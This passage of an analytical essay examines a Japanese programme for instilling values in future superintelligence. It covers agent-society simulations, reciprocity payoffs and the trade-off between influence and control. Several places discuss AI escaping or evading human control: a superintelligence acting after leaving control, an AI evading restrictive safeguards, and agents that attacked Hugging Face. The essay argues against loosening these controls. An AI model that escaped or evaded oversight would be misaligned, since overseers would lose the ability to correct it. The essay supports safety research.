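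Even a modest concern for people could be enough to make an AI keep helping them. If the AI values their welfare enough to offset 0.6 of the cost of helping, the effective cost falls to 0.4 and the threshold for *w* falls to 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Helping is then stable at *w* = 0.9. People couldn't have secured this help by trade alone, so the AI's early values matter most when people have little to offer.

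### What simulations have found

Researchers can test some of these ideas by simulating societies of AI agents. *Strategic Approaches to Guiding Superintelligence Ethics* (Yamakawa and Hayashi, 2024) proposed "superintelligent ethics induction", which would make a superintelligence more likely to develop altruism after it leaves human control. The abstract describes socio-economic simulations of how people might intervene to encourage this, but gives no design details, numbers or results. In the PSS text a few weeks later, Yamakawa still described such simulations as future work, and in December 2025 he and his co-authors listed large-scale tests as a future challenge. The programme's own simulations are therefore not yet evidence that influence works.

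Nagoya University's *Artificial intelligence can evolve into more selfish or cooperative personalities* describes a study by Reiji Suzuki and Takaya Arita of how cooperation evolves among agents that use language models. They gave each agent a written description of its personality, and a language model used it to choose the agent's moves in a game that rewards selfishness in the short run. Personalities that did well spread to later generations, with small changes in wording. Selfish agents displaced groups that had become too cooperative.

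The payoffs in the reciprocity example show why this can happen. When all agents always help, each earns 2 per round. A newcomer that accepts help but never gives it earns 3, so its strategy spreads. Once every agent has adopted it, they all earn nothing. Unconditional kindness is therefore a poor norm to give an AI society if its members compete. A norm of helping only those who help in return would survive better, but it would exclude people who had nothing to give.

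Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a richer simulation, in which language-model agents with different moral dispositions live as prehistoric hunter-gatherers. The agents perceive their surroundings, remember, reason and make decisions, so the researchers can study how thought affects the evolution of morality. The field is young, and *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (2025) reports that earlier methods barely supported research on the subject.

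The results will be hard to apply to superintelligence, whatever dispositions succeed in such a society. Language models learn from human writing, so their agents may cooperate because people in similar stories do. The researchers also set the rewards and decide what the agents can do, while a superintelligence might find options they didn't include. Most importantly, hunter-gatherers need each other, but a superintelligence might not need people.

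A more relevant experiment would include a weak group that can return almost nothing and test whether the stronger agents keep helping it. Researchers could vary the agents' early training, how much they give up by helping, and the chance that others punish neglect, then repeat the experiment with more capable models. It would count against the Japanese programme if more capable models abandoned the weak group sooner. Continued help despite competition would be encouraging, although the agents might still behave differently outside a simulation.

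*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that norms that emerge among agents may be inefficient, unstable or unjust, depending on how the process starts and how feedback shapes it. It also describes a hybrid approach, in which designers provide the first norms and agents develop them further. EME is close to this. Punishment and evaluation by third parties can help stabilize norms, including bad ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had rules for working together.

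### A modest gain and its possible price

Supporters can accept most of these doubts and still think influence is worth pursuing. The AI Alignment Network describes its groundwork for giving AIs human values as "raising a probability, not providing a guarantee". That is a reasonable aim when so much is at stake, and nobody has to prove the plan will work before trying it. But supporters still need some reason to expect the probability to rise, and the simulations don't yet provide one. Early values are the best candidate for such a reason because people already know how to change how present-day models behave through training.

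The attempt could also do harm by weakening efforts to control or halt AI. Competition for money is a minor concern while the Japanese programme remains small, but the programme's message that control is infeasible could matter more. Governments that hear it may put less effort into control, and AI companies could use it as an excuse not to try.

Some of the proposals also conflict directly with a halt. In the branching scenarios, Yamakawa acknowledged that delay could give people more time to align AI, but suggested that they might need to deploy reasonably well-aligned superintelligences "at the most opportune moment". His PSS list includes preparing to increase intelligence as quickly as possible once superintelligence exists. Someone who expects superintelligence to arrive anyway might find this sensible, but it would be reckless if a halt were still possible.

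In the NAIA text, Yamakawa warned that overly restrictive safeguards would give an AI a reason to evade them. He may be right about an AI that already has its own aims and could escape. But an AI that would turn on people because of their safeguards is already dangerous, and loosening the safeguards could make its escape easier. Before removing a restriction, developers would need strong evidence that it was doing more harm than good.

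Yamakawa's NAIA plan keeps some controls, including alignment, monitoring and kill switches for the transition. It treats basic safeguards, such as a ban on large-scale harm, as non-negotiable, and regular audits would determine how much freedom each AI receives. This makes the plan easier to combine with control than the contrast between the two paradigms suggests.

A final example shows how much damage to control would cancel the benefit of work on influence. Suppose control has a 40% chance of holding, and a tolerable future is certain if it holds. If control fails, the chance of a tolerable future is 10%, which work on influence raises to 13%. The overall chance then rises from 46% to 47.8%. But if that work also lowered the chance of keeping control by more than about two percentage points, humanity would be worse off than without it.

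Some of the work carries almost no such risk. Researchers can study norms among weak agents, test AI monitors and train models to care about people without giving up any power to correct them. Handing AIs authority that people can't take back is far riskier, because it gives up control for a benefit that nobody has yet measured.
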